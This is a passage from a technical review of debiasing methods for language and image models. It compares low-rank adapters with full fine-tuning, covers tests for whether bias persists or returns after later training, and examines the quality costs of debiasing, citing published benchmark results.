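Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, combined adapters with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), using swapped sentences from Wikipedia. Their adapters are an older type, small added layers that reduce the data to fewer dimensions, apply a non-linear function and expand the result again. Like low-rank adapters, they train few parameters and leave the original weights frozen, but the non-linear function means they can't be merged into $W$. The table gives the percentage of stereotyped choices, averaged over five runs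 for the trained models.

| Bias and model | CrowS-Pairs, original | Full | Adapter | StereoSet, original | Full | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 57.3 | 56.1 | 51.7 | 60.3 | 56.4 | 56.0 |
| Gender, GPT-2 | 56.9 | 55.9 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 61.9 | 60.3 |
| Race, BERT | 62.3 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| Race, GPT-2 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Religion, BERT | 62.9 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
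| Religion, GPT-2 | 62.9 | 54.9 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 62.1 |

For gender bias, the adapters did at least as well as full fine-tuning on every test, while training less than 0.3% as many parameters. Full fine-tuning may be able to do better than it did here, since it raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30 to 82, while the adapter raised it only to 35.

Neither method was reliable for race and religion, and some scores got worse. Larger adapters didn't solve the problem. Xie and Lukasiewicz blame the word lists, which are shorter for race and religion and contain more ambiguous words. Full fine-tuning also failed in most of these cases even though it can change every weight, which supports their explanation. The only case where full fine-tuning clearly succeeded and the adapter didn't was religion in GPT-2, measured on CrowS-Pairs.

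### Why the results differ

| | Das and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Xie and Lukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the training | Fewer toxic completions | Tasks unrelated to fairness | Text balanced between groups |
| Adapters | Low-rank, rank 2–64 | Low-rank, rank 1–4,096 | Small extra layers, 16–384 dimensions |
| Measure of bias | Toxicity, judged by Tulu | Gaps between groups, choice of gender | CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet |
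| Runs per result | 1 | 5 for the main classification tests | 5 |

The studies' different aims explain much of their disagreement. Ding and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that don't teach fairness, so they measured whether adapters make bias worse as a side effect. Das and colleagues measured how well adapters learn to avoid toxic text. An adapter that changes the model too little could look harmless in the first experiment but would do badly in the second.

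Ding and colleagues also made sure their adapters learned the task as well as full fine-tuning, sometimes by raising the rank. Das and colleagues report only one learning rate, 0.00005, for the toxicity experiment. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and adapters usually need a much higher one than full fine-tuning. In mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public set of experiments on Qwen3-4B, the best rate for adapters was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. The low-rank models in the toxicity experiment may therefore have learned too slowly.

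Das and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, with 256 sentences in each update. If the original model had produced 500 toxic completions, there would be 2,500 positive alternatives, enough for only about ten updates. Since $BA$ starts at zero, ten small updates might leave it close to zero. They found that the adapters' predictions stayed much closer to the original model's than those of full fine-tuning did. Too little training could explain this, but so could too low a rank. Repeating the experiment with the best learning rate for each method would show which explanation is right.

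The judge, Tulu, may have favoured full fine-tuning too. It also chose the toxic examples and wrote the replacements, so a model that had learned to write like Tulu could get better ratings just for the resemblance. Das and colleagues did compare Tulu's ratings with their own and found that the sentences it missed were mostly ambiguous, not openly offensive.

Measurement can also exaggerate differences in bias. When Ding and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about the gender of people who wrote restaurant reviews, fully fine-tuned Llama-2 preferred "Yes" for more than 99% of 50,000 reviews, while the version with an adapter preferred "No" 99% of the time. An auditor could mistake this for a huge difference in gender bias, when each model mostly preferred one word regardless of the review.

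### When adapters match full fine-tuning

General research on adapters helps to distinguish a lack of capacity from poor settings. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that well-configured adapters can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Hugging Face has a guide to this work under the same title. Adapters need about a third less computation because training normally involves three large multiplications per layer, and an adapter avoids the one that calculates the gradient for $W$.

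*LoRA Without Regret*, a reader's notes on that work, lists the conditions: the dataset should be small or medium-sized, and adapters should cover the feed-forward layers as well as attention. Large batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. By these standards, the 256-sentence updates in the toxicity experiment and the attention-only adapters on OPT were questionable. Xie and Lukasiewicz also got better results from adapters after the feed-forward layers than from a method that modifies attention.

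Low-rank adapters run out of capacity as the training data grows. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained adapters to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example contained about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a debiasing sentence. A rank-8 adapter should therefore have room for a few thousand short sentences, which is another reason to suspect the learning rate in the experiment by Das and colleagues.

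*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measured how much general ability models lose when trained on code or mathematics. After instruction training on code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on general tests and one with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509. After training on mathematics, a model with a rank-256 adapter scored 0.567, only slightly above the fully fine-tuned model's 0.559. Models with lower-rank adapters lost less general ability.

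*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that had learned the new task equally well and found that adapters still forgot less, so their smaller loss isn't only a result of learning less. At high learning rates, however, adapters forgot more than full fine-tuning did. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found a substantial loss with ordinary adapters, so an adapter can still need a preservation term. In that study, a penalty on changes that matter for the old abilities recovered roughly four percentage points.

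Forgetting less has a drawback for debiasing, because the model also learned its stereotypes in pretraining. An adapter trained on unrelated text will probably leave most of them intact. Removing them requires a training signal that targets them directly, as in BiasUnlearn and the work of Shen and colleagues.

### Choosing the rank

No single rank suits every bias. Shen and colleagues used 50 for an image generator, and the clinical-notes experiment suggests that 8 or 16 is enough for many text datasets. A developer can find a suitable rank by experiment:

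1. Start with rank 8 or 16 on both the attention and the feed-forward layers. Set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, as *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* recommends.
2. Try several learning rates, centred on about ten times the usual rate for full fine-tuning. Do this before changing the rank, because a rate that is too low looks much like a rank that is too low.
3. Double the rank and tune the learning rate again. mlsquare found that lower ranks work best with somewhat lower rates, so keeping one rate for all of them would be unfair to some.
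4. Compare the training loss, the bias on prompts that training didn't use, and general quality. Use several random seeds, and keep the lower rank if the differences are within the margin of error.

The clearest sign that the rank is too low is a training loss that levels off well above what a higher rank reaches on the same data. If both ranks reach the same training loss but bias remains on new prompts, the rank is probably not the problem. The training examples may be too narrow, such as prompts that cover only faces, or the training signal may not match the bias the test measures.

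A low-rank adapter can change the weights in only a few directions, and these may fit the most common pattern in the data and miss the rest. An average over gender, race and religion could hide this, so the developer should check each group and each kind of bias separately.

If the budget allows, it is useful to compare the adapter with one full fine-tuning run on a smaller model of the same family. If full fine-tuning removes the bias and a well-tuned adapter doesn't, using a higher rank or adapting more layers may help. If both fail, as they mostly did for race and religion in BERT and GPT-2, the developer should work on the data instead.

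## Whether the original bias persists

A debiased model can pass its audit and still contain the original bias. The bias can remain in four places, and each needs a different test.

| Where the bias might remain | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The stored weights | Run the model without its adapter, or compare its weights with the original ones |
| Internal processing | Copy internal signals from one run into another and see whether the bias follows |
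| Outputs that training didn't cover | Try new prompts, hint at a group instead of naming it, and give the model decisions to make |
| The model after later training | Repeat the audit after every change |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, with an unmerged low-rank adapter, the frozen weights still hold all of the original bias, even if the model's outputs are balanced when the adapter is on.

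### In the stored weights

Full fine-tuning or merging leaves a single set of weights, and nothing marks which of them hold the bias. An auditor can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but the size of the difference is a poor guide to whether the bias was removed, because a rank-1 change can remove an association and a much larger change may be unrelated to it.

Fine-tuning can also leave part of a bias untouched when every weight is free to change. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. For an example $x$ with the correct label $y$, the gradient of the error is

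$$\left(\sigma(w^{\top}x) - y\right)x$$

where σ turns the total into a probability. Each update is therefore a multiple of a training example. If a feature is zero in every example, its weight never changes.

Suppose a model scores job applicants on two numbers, one for a relevant degree and one for a man's first name, with weights of 1 and 2. A developer fine-tunes it on applications without names, so the second number is always zero. The first weight may change, but the second stays at 2, and the model will favour men again when applications include names. Large networks don't behave exactly this way, because their layers interact, but the example still suggests that debiasing data should contain the cue that triggers the bias.

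Liu and colleagues found that the debiasing they trained with BiasUnlearn also worked on other variants of the same model. They infer that bias becomes fixed in pretraining and survives fine-tuning. The result suggests that the variants store the bias in similar ways, but it can't show whether BiasUnlearn deletes the stored association or adds something that counteracts it.

### In internal processing

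*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) defines implicit bias as bias that a model encodes internally but that doesn't appear in its ordinary output. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to look for it.

Yahia and colleagues did this with activation patching, using sentence pairs such as the earlier one about "lazy" or "diligent" people in Italy. The procedure has four steps:

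1. **Clean run.** Give the model both sentences, record the activations for every word at every layer, and measure how strongly the model prefers the stereotype.
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy". The model can no longer tell which country the sentence is about, so any preference that depends on the country should weaken.
3. **Patched run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but restore one of the recorded activations, for one word at one layer.
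4. **Comparison.** Do this for each word and layer in turn. If restoring an activation brings the preference back, the bias depends on information carried at that point.

Let $L$ be the average difference in log probability between the stereotyped sentence and the other one, adjusted for length. The effect of restoring an activation is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

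If the preference is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.08 in the patched run, the effect is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75, which means that patching that one activation restored three quarters of the lost preference.

The team compared OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B before and after post-training. The layers and words that mattered were nearly the same in both versions of each model. The team then copied activations between the two versions, in both directions. The copied activations restored the preference about as well as the model's own did, so the later layers evidently still use the signal in the same way.

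The strength of the preference changed a little more. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo and 9.7% in Qwen but fell by 8.9% in Llama. For racial stereotypes, it fell slightly in all three models.

The same test would be more informative on a debiased model than on these models, which had only ordinary post-training. If activations from the original model made the debiased one prefer stereotypes again, that would mean its later layers could still turn the signal into a biased answer, and the debiasing was blocking the signal earlier. An auditor who tries this should report the raw values of $L$, because the clean and corrupted runs give almost the same $L$ in a well-debiased model, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

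### Does debiasing belong in pretraining?

The patching experiment is part of a study of more than 780 checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training. As described earlier, bias in OLMo 2 1B rose steeply within about the first 7% of pretraining and then leveled off. Bias followed a similar pattern in the other models the team tracked, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The team uses this timing as part of its case for debiasing during pretraining.

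Their own experiments with pretraining data make this less convincing. They compared 25 models of about a billion parameters, trained in the same way on different data recipes. The recipes varied the sources, the quality filters and the mix of two large web datasets, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7. The overall pattern of bias stayed similar throughout:

- Removing text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests.
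- Models trained only on Dolma or only on DCLM scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet. A mixture with 75% DCLM scored 63.5%, which was worse than either.
- Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one dataset and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

Many of these differences are about as large as the benchmarks' sampling error. Changing the random seed made little difference to the overall scores, but across ten seeds the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points, probably in part because CrowS-Pairs has few sentences of that kind.

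None of the 25 recipes was meant to reduce bias, so these results, like the post-training ones, don't show which stage is better for a targeted change. There is evidence that both can work. Rewriting references to gender and race before pretraining reduced bias in the small models of Trhlik and colleagues. BiasUnlearn brought finished models close to 50% on two benchmarks, so a model can still unlearn bias after pretraining.

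### In outputs that training didn't cover

*Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), an early study by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, found that gender bias persisted in word embeddings after debiasing. Popular methods had reduced each word's link to an explicit gender direction, but words with female stereotypes still clustered together, as did words with male ones. A program could therefore recover much of the original bias from the words' neighbours. A low-rank adapter that deletes a single gender direction could have the same weakness.

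In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models made harsher judgements about speakers of African American English than about speakers of Standard American English, even when the text never mentioned race. Training on human feedback had reduced openly racist statements but not this prejudice. An audit that only uses direct questions about Black people would miss it.

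Bai and colleagues found something similar by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people pair groups with traits. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models such as GPT-4 mostly refused to agree with stereotypes but still showed bias on the adapted test, most strongly for race. Larger models tended to show more bias. But pairing words is an unusual task, so bias on this test doesn't show that a model will treat people differently in normal use.

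*ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses questions closer to ordinary ones. The questions are about people and don't include enough information to answer them. Each person's group is indicated by characteristics instead of being named. Without special instructions, the open-weight models had an average bias score of 0.31, where 0 is ideal, compared with about 0.06 when the questions named the groups.

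An instruction to avoid bias lowered the average implicit bias score to 0.13, and a few worked examples lowered it to 0.06. The effects varied widely across models and types of bias. With the instruction, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 0.02, but Phi-4-mini's rose from 0.28 to 0.30. Worked examples had little effect on caste bias. Neither method changes the model's weights, so these results show how well a prompt can suppress bias, and the bias may return when a user omits the prompt.

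### The size of a bias and its pattern

A bias can shrink and still favour the same groups for the same jobs. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured both the size and the pattern of bias with WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model must decide which worker the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she".

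They did this first using the model's next-word probabilities and then using a multiple-choice prompt with no worked examples. The table gives the average absolute gap in percentage points and the correlation between the two sets of gaps.

| Model | Gap, next-word probabilities | Gap, multiple-choice prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0.94 |
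| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 0.97 |

The study also tested Mistral 7B, but its published results for this prompt are identical to those of Llama 3 8B, presumably because of a copying error.

Sivakumar and colleagues stress the high correlations, which they describe as strong bias transfer. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps. If a prompt cut every gap to a tenth of its size, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap fell by more than half while the pattern stayed almost the same, so an audit should report both the correlation and the average gap.

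Instruction tuning had a similar effect. It reduced Mistral's average gap from 40.9 to 34.1 points, and the correlation between the original and tuned versions was 0.99.

Some debiasing prompts did change the pattern. One method has the model reason with neutral placeholders before it sees the original words. In Llama 3 8B, it cut the gap from 27.8 to 5.7 points and the correlation to 0.69, but in Mistral and Falcon the correlation stayed above 0.9. Telling Llama 3 8B the opposite of the stereotype, for example that most flutists are men, cut the gap to 9.3 points and turned the correlation negative, at −0.47, so the model now leaned the other way on many jobs.

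Image generators can also behave differently on prompts outside the tuning set. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes TIME, a method that edits cross-attention weights much as Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does. For each job, the researchers adjusted the strength of the edit until a prompt like "A photo of a teacher" produced roughly equal numbers of women and men. They then tried five other prompts for each job, such as "A CEO laughing".

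On those prompts, women's share fell from 85% to 35% among teachers and rose from 29% to 62% among lawyers. Among CEOs, it rose from 4% to only 35%. An audit that reused the tuning prompt would have missed the overshoot for teachers and lawyers and the shortfall for CEOs.

The edits also spread to related jobs. After an edit for physicians, the model drew more balanced groups of surgeons and neurologists. This looks helpful, but it makes several edits hard to combine, because each one shifts the results of the others. The team scored imbalance as

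$$\delta = \frac{|F - 50|}{50}$$

where $F$ is the percentage of women, so 0 is an even split and 1 means that everyone is the same gender. Editing one job at a time reduced the average from 0.57 to 0.28. Editing all the jobs in one model reduced it only to 0.48.

### When the model learns a new task

A bias can survive when a model is trained again for a new task, even if the new data are balanced. Salman and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. They first trained a model to label faces as old or young, using photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young. They then trained it on equal numbers of old and young women. When tested on photographs of men, it still tended to label them as old.

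Adding men to the new data, balanced by age, didn't remove the bias either, but in that experiment the researchers retrained only the last layer. They also tested an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in the original data. In the new data, the square appeared equally often with every category. Retraining only the last layer left some of this bias in place, while retraining all the layers removed it.

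Balanced data can therefore work if they include the cue and training can change the layers that respond to it. Low-rank adapters can be placed throughout a network, so the failure with frozen layers doesn't mean adapters would fail too.

Full fine-tuning may not remove a bias if the new data don't contain the cue that triggers it. Models trained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Researchers fine-tuned all the layers of such models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles with no tennis balls. Adding a yellow circle to the test pictures still skewed these models' answers, but it didn't skew those of models trained only on CIFAR-10.

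Models can also relearn a bias from new data after debiasing has reduced it. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, debiased seven masked language models using three methods: counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), removing gender from the models' internal representations, and increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They then trained the models to guess a person's occupation from a biography, judge whether two sentences have similar meanings, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

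All three methods improved scores on sentence-pair tests. Bias also fell in the similarity task, but in the other two tasks it was generally higher than in models that had not been debiased. Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to the task data. The dataset for the third task contained about 140,000 masculine words and 56,000 feminine ones. Labels can also be biased, for example if annotators decide that "A nurse is walking" implies "A woman is walking".

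Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias every 500 steps during task training and found that it rose in treated and untreated models alike. They describe this as relearning, but the rise doesn't prove it, because a model that hasn't yet learned a task does about equally badly for women and men, so the gap between them starts small. A fairer test compares treated and untreated models after the same number of steps, and some treated models did worse on that comparison as well.

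Jin and colleagues had concluded the opposite in 2021, that the benefit of debiasing survives task training. Kaneko and colleagues object that that study covered only one model and two datasets. Their own models are small by current standards and predict missing words instead of writing text, so neither result shows what would happen in a current chatbot.

Another option is to debias during task training. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) does this for BERT models with distributionally robust optimisation, which focuses training on the cases where the model does worst instead of on its average error. The paper reports a significant reduction in bias with little loss of performance.

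### When suppressed content returns

Later training can also weaken concept erasure. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After they continued training on three sets of cartoon-style pictures without overt nudity, the models again generated images of naked people more often.

To judge how much of an intervention survives, an auditor needs a control: the original model with the same later training. Let $b$ be the amount of bias or unwanted content. The share of the benefit that remains is

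$$R = \frac{b_{\text{original, retrained}} - b_{\text{treated, retrained}}}{b_{\text{original}} - b_{\text{treated}}}$$

A value of 100% means the treated model has kept its whole advantage, and 0% means it has kept none. The table gives the percentage of pictures that show exposed body parts, for prompts likely to produce them.

| Version | Before later training | After, average of three datasets | Benefit that remains |
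|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.5 | 50.8 | |
| ESD with full fine-tuning | 11.5 | 27.4 | 52% |
| ESD as an adapter, attached during later training | 4.5 | 17.1 | 65% |
| ESD as an adapter, detached and reattached | 4.5 | 6.1 | 86% |

With full fine-tuning, the model lost about half the benefit. Kim and colleagues got the best result by detaching the safety adapter, training a second adapter for the cartoon style on the original model, and then running the model with both. With another erasure method, this procedure kept nudity at 1.8%, compared with 29.1% when the safety adapter stayed attached during the later training.

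A developer could treat a debiasing adapter the same way, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that, and two adapters that work separately may interfere when combined. Their test, like the earlier test of ESD, didn't compare women and men.

Later training can partly undo other interventions too. In *No Safe Dose*, fine-tuning on safe, attractive pictures made an image generator trained on filtered data less safe, and CLIP models trained on balanced data regained much of their representation bias when the last tenth of training used ordinary data.

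### Gender balance in an edited generator

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reduction in gender bias survives later training. The researchers edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE to balance women and men across jobs, then trained it further in four ways.

Three of the four methods, full fine-tuning, a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and DoRA, used 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga *Naruto*. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The fourth method, DreamBooth, taught the model a new word for a particular object or pet. The table shows the imbalance score δ for six jobs.

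| Job | Original | Edited | Then full fine-tuning | Then DoRA | Then LoRA | Then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Teacher | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Housekeeper | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Farmer | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Lawyer | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Hairdresser | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
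| Average | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The CEO scores of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.70 correspond to gender splits of about 94% to 6%, 75% to 25% and 85% to 15%. The scores are not shares of men, so 0.50 does not mean an even split. The paper's main text calls the score a gender ratio, but its supplement defines it with the formula given earlier.

*Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) also measured the unedited model and found that women made up 5.6% of the CEOs, 30% of the lawyers and 81% of the teachers. Under that definition, these shares give scores of 0.89, 0.40 and 0.61, close to those in the table. The edit therefore left a large imbalance in every job before any further training.

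He et al. conclude that edits generally fail to persist, but their results for gender don't support this. They count any change in the score as a loss, even an improvement. The largest "degradation" they report is for teachers after LoRA, where the score fell from 0.53 to 0.24, much closer to an even split. The average for all six jobs also improved after LoRA.

Chance is another problem, because the paper reports only 30 pictures per job. For a job with a score near 0.55, the scores of two batches that size from the same model would differ by about 0.17 on average. The average change after full fine-tuning, DoRA and LoRA was smaller, at 0.115. For CEOs, the rise from 0.50 to 0.70 amounts to three more pictures of the majority gender out of 30.

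The calculation is rough, because some of the published scores can't come from exactly 30 pictures. With 180 pictures per job, the difference expected by chance would be about 0.07. The DreamBooth results provide a check that doesn't depend on the number of pictures. According to the paper, DreamBooth freezes every existing weight and adds only a new word, so it shouldn't affect a prompt about a housekeeper. But the housekeeper score moved by 0.16, and the average change was 0.057. Full fine-tuning may have had some real effect beyond this, but it made the scores clearly worse for three jobs and clearly better for one.

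The study also includes the control needed to calculate $R$. After full fine-tuning, the unedited model had an average score of 0.77 and the edited one 0.61, so about 73% of the edit's benefit remained. The figure was also 73% for DoRA and 82% for DreamBooth. For LoRA it was about 125%, so the benefit had grown. These percentages are also uncertain because they come from only six jobs, but none of them suggests that the edit disappeared.

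He and colleagues recommend LoRA for preserving edits, but their experiment can't show that it is safer in general than full fine-tuning. According to the methods section, the LoRA and DoRA adapters changed only the text encoder, while UCE edits the denoising network. If so, the adapters did not change the edited weights. But according to the supplement, the text encoder stayed frozen, so the reason for any difference between the methods is unclear.

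The team also used UCE to suppress unsafe content and had people label pictures for 50 prompts. The edit reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 10 to 2. Later training raised the number to 8 with full fine-tuning, 5 with DoRA and 11 with LoRA. The generator's safety filter complicates the comparison because it blacked out seven of the edited model's pictures but none after full fine-tuning or DoRA. Some of the newly unsafe pictures may therefore be ones that the filter would previously have hidden.

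That can't explain all of the increase with LoRA, where the filter still blocked four pictures. In FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator, the filter was not involved, and the count fell from 11 to 3 after the edit, then rose to 7 after further training. That rise of four pictures in 50 could be chance. Together with the larger nudity experiment by Kim and colleagues, these results are reasonable evidence that suppressed content can return, but the evidence that a corrected gender balance reverts is weaker.

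### Retesting after each change

A debiasing result applies to one version of a model, so the developer should repeat the audit after further fine-tuning, adding or merging an adapter, replacing the text encoder, or compressing the weights.

1. Keep the prompts, seeds, labelling method and outputs from the first audit, along with copies of the original and debiased models.
2. Run the same audit on the changed model. If it uses several adapters, test the exact combination that users will get.
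3. If the budget allows, give the original model the same later training and calculate $R$. Without this control, a general effect of the new data can look like a failure of the debiasing. If the first intervention achieved little, $R$ will be unreliable, because it divides by a small number.
4. Use enough samples to detect the smallest change that would matter.
5. Report the direction of each change as well as its size, separately for each group and job.
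6. Add prompts that neither round of training used. They should include indirect cues such as names and dialect, requests that specify a group, and any decisions the model will help to make.
7. If the bias has grown, check the new training data first. Balance them or mix in some of the original debiasing examples, and then train again from the last version that passed.

At the last step, a developer with a separate debiasing adapter can also train the new adapter without it and then test the two together. If the combination fails, the developer can still return to either adapter alone. Once the adapters are merged, this requires having kept the separate files.

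## What debiasing costs in general quality

Debiasing often, but not always, makes a model worse at other things, and the damage can even improve a bias score. The damage has three main causes: curation can remove useful data, further training can overwrite other skills, and the model can stop using group information where it matters.

### How models lose quality

The first risk comes mainly from data curation before pretraining. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained four versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4, one on the unfiltered text and three on text filtered at different toxicity thresholds. The table shows the loss (lower is better) on three kinds of text.

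| Threshold | Documents kept | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text | Loss, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

The two looser filters had little effect on harmless text. The strictest one left the model predicting text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. The filtered model's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. People who read the models' writing noticed much less, with differences of at most 4% in how often they found it grammatical, comprehensible and consistent. The loss of quality therefore depends on how much the filter deletes. In *No Safe Dose*, where a filter deleted about one picture in 80, image quality scores hardly changed.

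Losing unrelated abilities is mainly a risk of full fine-tuning, because debiasing data, such as sentences about nurses and engineers, has no examples that would preserve skills like arithmetic. Low-rank adapters usually cause less forgetting, though not at high learning rates. Curating data before pretraining avoids this problem because it adds no later training stage.

Any of the methods can make a model ignore group information it needs. Swapping gender words turns "My mother was pregnant with me" into a sentence about a pregnant father, and a model trained on both versions learns to treat them as equally likely. An adapter that deletes the gender direction completely could leave a model unable to distinguish "mother" from "father". An image generator trained to draw equal numbers of women and men may do the same when asked for historical popes, who were all men.

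### How a damaged model can look fair

Because random choices give a perfect stereotype score, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, measured language ability as well as bias. They tested five methods on four small language models:

- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and increased dropout both train the model further.
- INLP and SentenceDebias remove gender directions from its internal representations.
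- Self-Debias works only while the model writes. It finds the words that a prejudiced text would use and makes them less likely.

The table shows the results for gender bias in GPT-2. The language score is how often the model gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one on StereoSet. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The team trained each model on these tasks before testing it.

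| Method | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Perplexity | Language score | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 | 73.0 |
| CDA | 64.0 | 35.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 |
| Dropout | 63.4 | 37.4 | 90.4 | 73.2 |
| INLP | 60.2 | 42.5 | 91.6 | 73.1 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 31.9 | 89.1 | – |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

SentenceDebias had the best stereotype score and by far the worst perplexity. StereoSet has a combined measure that is meant to penalise broken models. It multiplies the language score $L$ by a factor that depends on the stereotype score $S$:

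$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

By the table's figures, SentenceDebias raises this score from about 68 to 77, even though perplexity more than doubles, so developers should look at each measure separately.

Debiasing can lower quality without reducing bias. In one case, CDA made both the stereotype score and perplexity worse. Perplexity also depends on the test text. CDA improved BERT's perplexity, probably because the training sentences and the test text both came from Wikipedia.

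GLUE scores hardly changed after debiasing, and Meade and colleagues suggest that training on the tasks restored what debiasing had removed. The scores are therefore more reassuring for someone who plans to train the model on a task than for someone who will use it as it is.

### Whether the loss is avoidable

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, argue that debiasing need not reduce quality. (This is a different team from the one behind BiasUnlearn.) They divide gender bias into a part that comes from the word embeddings at the model's input and a part that comes from the later layers. Let $Y$ be the model's probability of "he" rather than "she" after a job title. With $x$ and $k$ as the current embeddings and layers, and $x_0$ and $k_0$ as unbiased ones, the total bias is

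$$\mathbb{E}[Y|x,k] - \mathbb{E}[Y|x_0,k_0] = \big(\mathbb{E}[Y|x,k] - \mathbb{E}[Y|x_0,k]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y|x_0,k] - \mathbb{E}[Y|x_0,k_0]\big)$$

DAMP corrects only the first bracket. GPT-2 generates sentence openings about a person such as a nurse, stopping where "he" and "she" are both plausible next words. Training then adjusts the embedding of "nurse" to make the two equally likely, while penalizing large changes to the embedding. The later layers stay frozen.

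The equation shows that the bias can be split into two parts, but changing an embedding could still do harm because the model uses the same numbers for everything else it has learned about nurses.

In the experiments, perplexity rose only slightly in three sizes of GPT-2 but doubled in the medium one, from 18.5 to 36.9. SentenceDebias also did little harm to the two largest models, so model size may matter more than which layer changes. The comparisons on the smaller models look unreliable. For example, the paper reports a perplexity of about 67 quadrillion for small GPT-2 after INLP, while Meade and colleagues measured 42.5.

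The BiasUnlearn results of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, are better evidence that the loss is avoidable.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Other recent studies show that the choice of method matters a lot. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting one kind of bias at a time. Three of the methods change the prompt or the model's activations. The fourth, BiasEdit, trains small networks to calculate changes to the weights.

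The combined StereoSet score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases. It got significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests on other kinds of bias. The paper concludes that most runs significantly reduced overall quality, but these figures don't support that conclusion. Smaller models generally lost more language ability.

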